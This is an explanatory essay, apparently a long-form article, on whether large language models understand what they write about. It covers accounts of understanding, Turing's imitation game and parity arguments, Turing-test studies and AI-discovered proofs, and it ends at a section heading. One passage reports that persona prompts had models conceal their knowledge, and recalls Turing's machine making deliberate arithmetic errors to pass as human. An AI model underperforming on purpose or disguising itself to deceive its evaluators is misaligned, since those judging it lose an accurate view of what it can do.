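# Do Large Language Models Understand What They Write About? The Turing-Style Argument and the Charge of Chauvinism

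## What does it mean to understand a topic?

Large language models, of which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known, are computer programs that learn to predict text from a very large body of writing and are then trained further to answer questions, reason and use tools. They write working software, prove theorems and explain university subjects, but people disagree about whether they understand any of it. Those who think they do often argue by comparison with other people. A teacher cannot see into a student's mind, but accepts that the student understands mechanics because the student can solve mechanics problems. This argument goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to judge machines by their conversation. Its defenders add that accepting such evidence for a person but rejecting it for a machine, without giving a reason, is a kind of chauvinism.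 Opponents reply that the same performance can have quite different causes in a machine, such as memorized answers.

Part of the disagreement is over what the word "understanding" means, so two researchers can agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it understands. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that researchers in different disciplines use "understanding" and "reasoning" in different ways, and that their unstated assumptions determine which evidence they count as relevant.

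### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number called a weight. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the outcome to the next layer. A training algorithm, not a person, sets the weights by repeatedly giving the network examples, measuring its error and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error.

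The network works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", which need not mean anything by themselves, and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The network turns each number into a vector, a long list of numbers that can encode possible meanings, and then adjusts the vector layer by layer based on the other tokens. The vector for "bat" may start with traces of both the animal and the sport, then lose those of the animal if "baseball" came earlier in the text. The mechanism for these adjustments is called attention, and the overall design is called the transformer.

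From the adjusted vectors the network computes a probability for every token that might come next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", most of the probability should fall on "be". The penalty in training is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6, so training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The program writes by picking a token from the distribution, adding it to the end of the text and running the network again.

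This first stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Engineers then train it further on examples of instructions with good replies. Human raters compare its answers, and another round of training makes the preferred kind more likely. Models that reason also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that these later stages change the same weights that hold what the network learned from text, so they do more than add polite behavior to a text predictor. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference from "its makers trained it to predict tokens" to "all it does is predict tokens". The inference fails because a training objective describes what shaped a system and leaves open what the system learned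 to do.

A model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, but developers can connect it to a search engine, a database or a program that runs code. The surrounding software treats some of the model's output as commands, carries them out and adds the results to the model's input.

### Which system is in question

Tools change what a model can do, and so what we should say about it. Lin cites GeneGPT, which let a language model query public genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions on which models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Results also depend on how people work with a model. In a 2024 trial that Lin also describes, physicians with access to GPT-4 diagnosed cases only 2 percentage points better than physicians with conventional resources, a gap that chance could explain, although GPT-4 by itself beat the conventional group by 16 points. A later trial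 changed how the two worked together. Physician and model judged each case separately, and the model then wrote a synthesis. The physicians' accuracy rose to between 82 and 85 percent, compared with 75 percent with conventional resources.

A claim about understanding therefore needs a named subject. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, rewrite every such claim as an answer to "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is what it is supposed to understand, and they distinguish four levels at which S may lie:

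- A base system is an architecture or technique, such as transformer language models in general. The human counterpart is a question about the species: do human beings understand language?
- A trained system is a particular model with its weights fixed, comparable to the graduates of one language school.
- An embedded system is a trained model with tools, a database or a person's prompts to draw on, like a graduate with pencil and paper.
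- A distributed system is the whole ensemble, for instance model and person together. Understanding may then belong to the ensemble without belonging to any member, as one might hold that the scientific community understands something that no single scientist does.

Commercial products make these levels hard to tell apart, because many of them pass a question to one of several models without telling the user which. Distinguishing the levels is still useful, because people who disagree about understanding are often talking about different things. A person who denies that "language models" understand physics is making a claim about every system of that type, including ones that do not yet exist, and the failures of one model cannot establish it. Observers who watch a model query a database and conclude that the model understands genomics may have tested the model and the database together.

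### Sentences, reasons and subjects

We must also specify T carefully, because understanding a sentence, understanding why something is so and understanding a whole subject are different. Suppose that Alice reads in a chemistry textbook that the ammonia molecule is shaped like a pyramid and that this shape makes it polar, so that one side carries more negative charge than the other. She understands the sentence and has good reason to trust the book, so she knows what causes the polarity. But when she is told that the water molecule is bent, she has no idea whether it is polar too. Morita (2024) uses this case in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause* to show that a person can know the cause of something without understanding why it is so. Even someone who understands why ammonia is polar might understand only a little chemistry, because understanding chemistry involves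 grasping how shape, charge, solubility and boiling point are related across many substances.

Philosophers distinguish several kinds of understanding. Linguistic understanding is grasping what words mean. Understanding-why is grasping why something is so, as in "Alice understands why ammonia is polar." Understanding a subject matter, as in "Alice understands chemistry," is what the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig calls objectual understanding. The distinction matters for language models because their skill with sentences is the least disputed thing about them, but it doesn't settle whether they understand why things are so or understand a subject.

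Alison Hills has given the most exact account of understanding-why. Let p be the fact to explain (ammonia is polar) and q the reason for it (its shape). On her view someone who understands why p must believe that p and that q is the reason, and must also have a set of abilities that she calls cognitive control. In the right circumstances the person can:

1. follow another person's explanation of why p;
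2. explain it in their own words;
3. infer p, or that p is likely, from q;
4. infer a similar fact p\* from a similar reason q\*;
5. find the reason q when given p;
6. find the reason q\* when given p\*.

Alice fails at the fourth. That ability and the sixth matter most in practice because they concern cases the person has not met before, where a good memory helps little.

Several philosophers doubt that these abilities distinguish understanding from knowledge. Emily Sullivan objects that knowledge requires abilities too. For example, a detective who knows that a client's wife is having an affair had to tell trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones. Morita answers that the detective uses an ability to gain knowledge, whereas a person who comes to understand gains an ability. Alice's skill in judging textbooks let her learn the fact about ammonia, but it doesn't enable her to say anything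 about water. Xingming Hu also objects that a child who says her toy car moves because she pushed it, but cannot say what would have happened without the push, does not even know the cause. Morita replies that the child lacks the concept of causation, which she would need to know any cause. That seems right, but Hu's objection keeps some force because knowing a cause already brings a little of the ability to answer "what if" questions. Understanding brings much more of the same ability, so the border between the two may be less sharp than Hills's list suggests.

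Understanding a whole subject involves seeing how the facts about it are connected. Kvanvig describes understanding as a grasp of "explanatory and conceptual connections" between pieces of information. Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, traces the idea to the Greek *episteme*, which many scholars now translate as "understanding", in the sense of seeing how parts of the world are systematically related. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, find wide agreement on this point and quote Ludwig Wittgenstein's phrase "seeing connections". Knowing single facts doesn't require seeing such connections. A person can know that it is raining without knowing anything about why it rains or when it will stop, and a student can memorise many facts from a textbook and understand very little.

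In his later work, Stephen Grimm explains why grasping a structure takes more than assenting to a list of its connections. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021), he compares the structure to a map whose points are variables and whose arrows show which variable depends on which. If a change in Z changes S, and a change in S changes both X and R, a person with the map in mind can imagine changing Z and trace the effects to X and R. Grimm calls such maps "mobile". A car mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and say what would happen if a given part failed. Understanding a topic, in the sense at issue when people ask whether language models understand physics or law, means grasping in this way how the parts of the subject depend on one another.

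Understanding therefore has degrees, since a person can grasp more or fewer of the connections, and do so more or less accurately. *Explicating objectual understanding* measures it by how well someone can use a theory of the subject, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified the person is in relying on it. Catherine Elgin argues that someone can have a false belief at the centre of a subject and still understand it to some degree. A child who thinks that humans descended from apes is wrong, strictly speaking, because humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape. Yet the child understands evolution better than someone who thinks that humans did not evolve. Similarly, Copernicus improved people's understanding of the planets by claiming that the earth goes round the sun in a circle, and Kepler improved it further by correcting the circle to an ellipse.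 The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives Duncan Pritchard's reply that scientists who work with a simplified law need not believe it, so they need not have any false beliefs. This reply works better for physicists who use a simplified gas law than for the child. Either way, even a central error does not show that a person understands nothing, and a fair test of a machine has to allow for that too.

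### Abilities and inner models

Chen and colleagues sort accounts of what it is to grasp a topic into two families. On an ability-based account, understanding means being able to do certain things, such as explain, predict and solve new cases. On a model-based account, it means having the right internal state, usually a representation that preserves the structure of the subject. A representation of how a disease spreads, for example, would preserve who is in contact with whom and who can infect whom.

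The ability view has two famous sources in twentieth-century philosophy. Wittgenstein held that the meaning of a word lies in its use. His followers extended this to understanding. They said a person understands "bottle" if they can use the word properly in varied situations, whatever goes on in their head. Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that acting intelligently means applying facts one has already considered. In a passage quoted in Small's *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, he held that knowing how to do something cannot be defined in terms of knowing that something is the case.

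This division resembles an older one between behaviourism and functionalism. Behaviourism here means the view that mental states are tendencies to behave in certain ways, so a behaviourist has to treat two systems with all the same behavioural tendencies as mentally alike. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its role in a system, meaning its links with inputs, behaviour and other inner states, and not by what the system is made of. A functionalist can therefore distinguish two systems with the same behavioural tendencies if their inner states play different roles, and can hold a model-based account of understanding whether the model is in neurons or silicon.

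Each family of accounts faces a difficulty. An inner representation might not guide what a person does. Someone whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who constantly misapplies it hardly understands it. Performance is always a finite sample, while the ability it is supposed to reveal covers cases nobody has tried. Many people who favour one account therefore borrow from the other, and Chen and colleagues allow for hybrids.

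They also describe two requirements that one may add to either account. The first is the right history. An image classifier puts a picture in "class 949", and that label stands for strawberries because the training pictures for the class showed strawberries. Philosophers disagree about whether human understanding requires the right history. Kvanvig imagines a reader whose dyslexia miraculously turns a history book full of errors into truths, and holds that this reader can still come to understand the period. Pritchard denies this because he thinks that a grasp of a subject has to come from a reliable source or method. The second requirement is conscious experience, which a mother appeals to when she tells her thirteen-year-old daughter, "You don't know what love is."

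### A table and a formula

Chen and colleagues test their accounts on two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP contains a table of observations: so far in one second, so far in two, and so on. EQUATION contains the formula

d = ½ × g × t²

where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. On a certain test LOOK-UP gives the right answer for 83 percent of the inputs and EQUATION for 76 percent. EQUATION can do worse because its formula leaves out air resistance, while the effect of the air is already present in LOOK-UP's observations.

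For a time missing from the table, such as 2.5 seconds, EQUATION computes ½ × 9.8 × 6.25 and returns 30.6 metres, which is close to the true distance for a dense object. LOOK-UP has no entry for that time, so it returns no answer.

| Account | What counts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ability-based, original test only | Share of right answers | LOOK-UP understands more, 83% to 76% |
| Ability-based, new cases included | Right answers to times outside the table | EQUATION understands something that LOOK-UP does not |
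| Model-based | What the program contains | EQUATION understands more, because it represents how distance depends on time |
| Either account, with the right history added | Causal connection to real falling objects | LOOK-UP may have a narrow understanding of the falls in its table; EQUATION may have a broader one, if measurements lie behind its formula |
| Either account, with conscious experience added | What, if anything, the program experiences | Nothing in the example separates the two |

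One missing time is a weak test, however. If LOOK-UP had an extra rule for averaging neighbouring entries, it would use 19.6 metres at two seconds and 44.1 at three to answer 31.9 metres for 2.5 seconds, only 1.2 metres too far. With entries for every tenth of a second, the error between entries would shrink to about a centimetre. The averaging fails only for times well beyond the last entry. An ability-based account therefore has to specify which range of new cases matters, rather than rely on a single one.

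EQUATION may understand falling better than LOOK-UP does while still understanding very little. It accepts only a time, so no one can ask it how far the object would fall on the Moon. A physics student could work that out by replacing g with the Moon's weaker gravity. EQUATION has something like the third and fourth abilities on Hills's list, since it can get from a time to a distance in both old and new cases, but it cannot follow or give an explanation. On Hills's full account, it does not understand at all why things fall as they do.

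Chen and colleagues present the disagreement through two scientists. Dr Benchmark thinks that performing well on tests is at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode, who would rather read the program's code, thinks that test results are only evidence of understanding, as a fever is evidence of an infection, and that the understanding itself lies in what the program contains. If new cases count, Dr Benchmark treats the answer of 30.6 metres as part of the understanding. Dr Decode treats it as a reason to suspect that the program contains a formula. If it turned out that someone had added an entry for 2.5 seconds to the table, the same correct answer would no longer give Dr Decode that reason.

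The distinction determines how far we can interpret a test result in the same way for different kinds of system. Law graduates must pass a bar examination before they may practise, and a high score normally counts as evidence that they have the knowledge, experience and judgment the work requires. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could score in the top tenth. If legal understanding consisted in achieving such a score, the model would have it. But if the score is evidence of understanding, it counts as evidence because law graduates who do well on the exam also tend to be able to handle a new client's case. Chen and colleagues warn that this link may not hold for a model, which has no experience of practice and may generalise differently from the graduates the examiners wrote the test for.

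## What is the Turing-style argument that language models understand?

The idea of judging machines by their answers, as examiners judge law graduates, is much older than language models. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began with the question "Can machines think?", decided that it was too vague to discuss, and replaced it with a question about a game. A man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

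This is the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test. In its usual modern form, the interrogator must tell a machine from a person. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of getting it right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure was a forecast, not a pass mark.

Success in the game counts as evidence that a machine thinks, but Turing allowed that a machine could think and still fail. It might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and lose for that reason. A man who pretended to be a machine would also lose, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away.

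### The oral examination

Turing's reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson is the passage that bears most directly on understanding. Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. Turing answered that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same standard, we could know that another person thinks only by being that person. Turing wrote that instead of arguing about whether others think, people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

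He then observed that examiners already use his game, with one player left out, to discover whether someone really understands a thing or has "learnt it parrot fashion". They call it a viva voce, or oral examination. Turing imagined such an examination for a machine whose sonnet begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which does scan. The machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Dickens's Mr Pickwick would not mind being compared to it. The machine answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

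In each question, the examiner changes one thing and asks what follows. To answer, the machine has to connect the metre of the line with the choice of word, and the choice of word with what people find flattering. Alison Hills's list includes abilities of this kind, such as giving an explanation and applying it to a similar case. Turing contrasted a machine that could keep this up with the "easy contrivance" that Jefferson had in mind, such as a recording of someone reading a sonnet. A recording could not answer a question that its makers did not expect. Turing wrote both sides of the conversation himself, so it illustrates what good evidence would look like but doesn't show that any machine had supplied it.

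The appeal to the polite convention is less convincing. We have more evidence that other people think than their conversation, because we know they have brains and childhoods like ours. A critic can therefore apply the convention to people but not to machines without having to doubt that other people think.

Turing also noticed that people stop being impressed by a machine's abilities once they hear how it works. If someone claims that no machine could ever use words properly or do something really new, describing a method by which one could does little to persuade them, because they think any such method must be mechanical and therefore "really rather base". *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) quotes a similar remark from 1948, that we are hardly tempted to imagine intelligence in something whose behaviour we can explain and predict. People often react the same way today when they learn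 that a language model produces its answers one token at a time.

This is a good reply to the argument that a system cannot understand because it has a mechanism, since brains have mechanisms too. But it does not answer objections to a particular mechanism. Turing himself refused to credit a recording with writing poetry because of how recordings work.

### The argument applied to language models

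Agüera y Arcas (2022), a Google researcher, made the case for the company's chatbot LaMDA in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* He told it that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke", and LaMDA said the bottle had broken. When he said he had dropped a violin on a bowling ball, it said the violin had. The two sentences have the same grammar, so the right answer depends on knowing which objects are fragile, and he notes that no page on the web had described these accidents. In another test, a woman leaves her glasses in a drawer and a man secretly moves them while she is away. LaMDA answered that she would look in the drawer first.

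Agüera y Arcas concludes that statistics amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense". People may grasp a concept superficially or deeply, and with or without experience of the thing itself. But he sees no way to tell "real understanding" from "fake understanding", and suggests that we drop the idea of fake understanding until someone finds a way. He does not extend this argument to feelings. Teachers routinely test whether students understand a concept, he writes, but it is unclear how anyone could test whether another being's feelings are real.

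The strength of this argument depends on the opponent. Someone who thinks that a system could pass every possible test of its behaviour and its internal workings and still not understand makes a claim that no evidence could count against. Many critics make a claim that is easier to check. A program that has only memorised answers, like LOOK-UP, should fail when the questions change, so we can test for at least this kind of fake understanding. Agüera y Arcas's own conversations show why we should. LaMDA also told him that it had a sense of smell, which it did not, and he describes its talk of a favourite island as "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without concern for the truth.

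Cappelen and Dever (2025) go further in *Going Whole Hog*, arguing that models like ChatGPT have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions as well as understanding. They too begin with the models' observable behavior. They say that people who begin instead with the low-level details of the computation, for example by saying that a model is just a predictor of words, commit the "Just an X" fallacy.

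The most prominent recent statement of the argument is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), four researchers in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science. They answer yes. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they start from how we assess other people. We infer that people understand from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, and do not "peer inside their heads to verify understanding". No single test is conclusive, but the evidence accumulates.

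This is an inference to the best explanation, in which one accepts the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence if it were true. Erika Johnson, who reported on the comment for the University of California San Diego, describes three levels of evidence:

- At the Turing-test level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation.
- At the expert level, it wins gold medals at olympiads, solves problems of doctoral standard in several fields, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters.
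- At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

In February 2026, the authors judged that the best models had reached the first two. They added that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, since hardly anyone makes revolutionary discoveries.

Defenders of the argument answer most objections by asking whether we would demand the same of a person. Models have no bodies, but we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. They do not set their own goals, but we would also call an oracle intelligent if it answered correctly whenever someone consulted it. They need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to learn the game can play just as well as one who took one. They assert falsehoods with confidence, but so do people with false memories.

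These replies work well against critics who demand perfection, but they are weaker against objections about what causes the performance. Elisa Freschi, commenting at Daily Nous, sees the enormous amount of text a model needs as a sign that it learns differently from a baby, who recognises a pattern after a few examples. The chess comparison doesn't answer her objection, because both chess masters presumably learned in the same way.

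### From general intelligence to understanding

Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that models have general intelligence, which is different from understanding a topic. They say a pocket calculator lacks general intelligence despite its superhuman arithmetic, because it can do nothing else. Understanding a topic does not require that breadth, since a person can understand chess and little else. And a highly intelligent person who has never studied chemistry does not understand it.

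To get from their conclusion to the claim that a model understands chemistry, we need evidence from chemistry itself. The model should be able to explain why ammonia is polar, work out whether an unfamiliar molecule is polar, and say what would change if the molecule's shape were different. We also need a reason to think that the model's answers come from a grasp of how shape, charge and solubility depend on one another, rather than from, say, memory of similar questions.

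The authors supply part of this in their reply to another objection, that models lack a world model, meaning an internal representation of how some part of the world works. They answer that a system has one if it is able "to predict what would happen if circumstances differed". This is close to Stephen Grimm's picture of understanding as a map on which a person can change one variable and trace the effects. But it replaces a question about what is inside the system with a question about its answers, and Dr Decode would not accept that change.

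### Models that pass for human

Researchers have also run the imitation game itself. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each round, an interrogator messaged a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then had to pick the human. The machines were three language models and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. Some models received only basic instructions and information about the game. Others were also told to play a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and never ends a sentence with a full stop.

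With this persona, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed for the human in 73 percent of its games, much more often than the real people it competed with. Those games lasted only five minutes. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) adds a study with fifteen-minute conversations, which used the newer GPT-5 because GPT-4.5 was no longer available.

| System | Persona | Chosen as human, 5 minutes | Chosen as human, 15 minutes |
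|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | Yes | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | No | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | No | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | Not tested |

A newer test took place in Finland in May 2026. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish judges to do better than American judges at telling the model from a human, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs considerably from the written language. They also let the model, ChatGPT 5.2, write its own instructions for playing a human. In 36 games, 17 judges picked the human, 16 picked the model and 3 were undecided. Many judges treated colloquial language as a sign of a real person, and those who relied on language were wrong more often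 than right.

Machines do not pass every version of the test. In *Human or Machine?*, a 2026 study of spoken conversation, human judges classified about 73 percent of the dialogues correctly. People can also miss detectable differences between humans and machines. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) used 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, in which the human judges had been right 54.6 percent of the time. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 identified the human in 77.9 percent of the pairs, and GPTZero, a program that looks for statistical patterns in text, did so in 89.4 percent.

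### Why solving problems is better evidence

Passing for human is weak evidence that a model understands chemistry, because hardly anyone asks about chemistry. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. The interrogators most often mentioned the style of the messages when they explained their verdicts.

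A model may even have to hide what it understands. The persona instructions told the model that it did not have "expansive world knowledge" and should not pretend to. This was good advice, because interrogators who picked a witness as the human for not knowing something were among those most likely to be right. Turing foresaw the problem and wrote that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic so that its accuracy would not give it away. In one of his sample exchanges, the player takes half a minute to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gives 105,621, which is wrong by a hundred. That answer might help a machine in the imitation game, although it would count as a mistake in an arithmetic test.

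The results in the table support the same conclusion. The persona raised GPT-4.5's success rate from 36 to 73 percent, but instructions to use slang and leave out full stops cannot have doubled its understanding. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, which works largely by repeating the user's words and can't solve problems in any subject.

Jones and Bergen reply that tricks of style cannot fully explain the models' success, because a model has to seem more human than the real people it competes with. This is a fair point about how well the models imitate people, but Jones and Bergen themselves say that the test measures how closely a witness matches the interrogator's idea of a human being. Segersven and Henttonen likewise treat it as a test of whether a system can pass as a member of a particular social world. They describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang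 and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

Solving a problem, by contrast, requires getting the subject matter right. Whether a proof is valid or a program runs doesn't depend on how its author comes across. The harder and less familiar the problem, the fewer ways there are to solve it without understanding how the facts involved are related. The problems that models now solve therefore matter more to the argument than their success at passing for human.

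Turing's oral examination is like problem-solving in this respect, but it needs a different judge from the imitation game. According to Rapaport, Turing said in 1952 that the jury should not be expert about machines. An oral examiner has to be an expert in the subject, or fluent wrong answers will get through. Rapaport doubts whether a model's account of why it said something can be trusted, since it may be made up afterwards. This matters less if the examiner asks about the subject rather than the model's reasons. For example, the examiner can check that "a spring day" would leave the line a syllable short, whether or not that was why the machine chose "summer's".

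### Three versions of the argument

The writers discussed so far do not all argue in the same way, and an objection that defeats one form of the argument may leave another untouched. The constitutive version comes closest to Agüera y Arcas's view. On this version, the skill is the understanding:

- **C1.** To understand a topic is to be able to explain it, solve new problems in it and say what would happen if things were different.
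- **C2.** This model can do all of that in chemistry.
- **C3.** Therefore this model understands chemistry.

Most of the famous philosophical objections attack C1. One involves a lookup-table machine, which holds a conversation by retrieving stored replies. If such a machine could have every ability that C1 mentions and still understand nothing, then C1 is false. In another, John Searle's Chinese room, a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word of the language. People who think that understanding requires more than these abilities, whether contact with the world, consciousness or beliefs, also reject C1. Critics who say that models have memorised their answers, or who point to their strange mistakes, attack C2 instead, because they doubt that the models' success extends to new cases.

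The evidential version treats the skill as a sign of understanding, as the *Nature* comment treats it as a sign of intelligence:

- **E1.** This model explains chemistry well and solves a wide range of problems in it.
- **E2.** The best explanation is that the model grasps how the parts of chemistry depend on one another.
- **E3.** Therefore this model probably understands chemistry.

The lookup-table machine is a much weaker objection to E2 than to C1. Defenders often point out that a table of replies to every possible conversation would be larger than the visible universe. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, calls this true but beside the point, since the example is meant to show only that good answers do not guarantee intelligence. He is right about C1, but E2 is a claim about what explains an actual machine's success, and a table that nobody could build does not explain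 it.

The serious threats to E2 are explanations that could be true of real models. Millière and Buckner describe a debate over whether the models' performance comes from human-like capacities or from shallow pattern matching. The memory objection, the objection that models only predict the next word, and the argument from strange mistakes all rely on some version of the pattern-matching explanation. Searle's more radical objection is that running a program can never produce understanding, so understanding cannot explain what a program does, however well it performs.

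Probability theory shows how much a test result should count. Let U be the claim that a system understands the topic, and E the result that it passes the test. Then

odds of U after the test = odds of U before the test × P(E | U) / P(E | not U)

where P(E | U) is the probability of passing if the system understands, and P(E | not U) the probability of passing if it does not. Take some invented figures. Suppose that 90 percent of students who understand mechanics pass an exam and only 5 percent of the others do. A pass then multiplies the odds that a student understands by 18. Now suppose that a model has read thousands of old exam papers, and would pass 90 percent of the time with understanding and 60 percent of the time without it. The same pass multiplies the odds by only 1.5. With new questions that resemble nothing in the old papers, the 60 percent should fall, and a pass would again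 be strong evidence.

The parity version is about fairness, and Turing's remarks on the polite convention are its ancestor:

- **P1.** When a person performs this well in chemistry, we accept that the person understands it.
- **P2.** This model performs just as well.
- **P3.** We may treat the same performance differently only if there is a relevant difference between the person and the model.
- **P4.** Nobody has shown such a difference.
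- **P5.** Therefore we should accept that this model understands chemistry.

Anyone who accepts P1 to P4 but rejects P5 is guilty of special pleading, which means exempting a case from a general standard without giving a relevant reason. Few people dispute P3. The strange mistakes count against P2, because a model that fails where no competent chemist would has not performed just as well. Most other objections are attempts to refute P4 by naming a difference, such as the way models learn, their lack of a body or their lack of consciousness. Maudlin's complaint of false symmetry is also an objection to P4, since he holds that knowing that a human produced an answer is itself relevant evidence.

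Giving up P1 would also satisfy the demand for fairness. For example, a teacher who discovers that a program can pass the chemistry exam from memory may wonder whether some of the students who passed did the same, and set everyone a harder exam.

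## Which real problems do language models solve, and how much of the work is theirs?

An unsolved problem is a better test of understanding than an exam question because there is no answer to remember. It is also harder. If the problem is famous, people who knew all the usual methods have already failed to solve it, whereas examiners pick questions that students can solve with the methods taught in the course.

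Suppose, again with invented figures, that someone who understands a field has a 1 percent chance of solving one of its famous open problems, and that someone who doesn't understand it has a 1 in 100,000 chance. By the formula for updating odds, a solution multiplies the odds that the person understands the field by 1,000. A failure barely changes those odds, multiplying them by 0.99, because nearly everyone fails.

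The second figure may be too low for a computer. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which is about colouring maps, with a program that checked more than a thousand cases. Hardly anyone concluded that the computer understood maps, because the two mathematicians had worked out which cases to check and why those were enough. The problem must also have been unsolved. The mathematician Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), 14 of them were already in earlier papers. So for each result we need to know what the model did, what people did, and how anyone knows the answer is right.

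### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is a kind of logic puzzle in which one must decide whether a list of true-or-false variables can be set so that every clause in a formula is true. Each clause offers three options, such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible settings, about a billion for 30 variables, but cleverer methods need fewer steps than trying them all. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems, the best method known in August 2026 took roughly 1.307ⁿ steps, or about 2^(0.386n).

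In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a limit to this kind of progress. As the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), their Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that for some number c greater than zero, every method needs at least 2 to the power cn steps. If it is true, researchers might lower 0.386, but never below c. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the hypothesis.

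It is false. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, each released an algorithm that gets below every such floor. In OpenAI's version the exponent is, up to a constant factor,

n × log log n / √(log n)

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any c, but it shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is about 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰ and still 0.13 when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so the result is a theorem about what is possible and does not give anyone a faster program.

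According to the provenance statement in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October, in 14 million tokens of output and with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. Hexagon, the website that hosts the paper, labels the text as primarily AI-generated and adds "Human understanding: some parts".

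Both companies also produced a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof spells out every step, and a small program called a kernel accepts or rejects each one. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) objects that AI models wrote Anthropic's Lean proof and copies of the same models reviewed it. This matters less than it seems to, because the kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. But the kernel does not check whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper, and Anthropic left that comparison to AI models too. Szeider made the comparison for OpenAI's proof and found that the Lean version correctly states a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook's *An elementary refutation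 of ETH* (2026) reported another a month later. Simplifying a proof normally requires following it, so this work was another kind of check on the original proofs.

Fortnow also explains what follows from the result. Theorems that assumed the hypothesis lose their support, but their conclusions may still be true. The new algorithm does not speed up the travelling salesman problem, because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT takes too many variables. Someone who understands the theory of computation grasps connections like these. The proof answers only one question, but an examiner in Turing's style could ask the model about these connections too.

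### The invariant subspace problem

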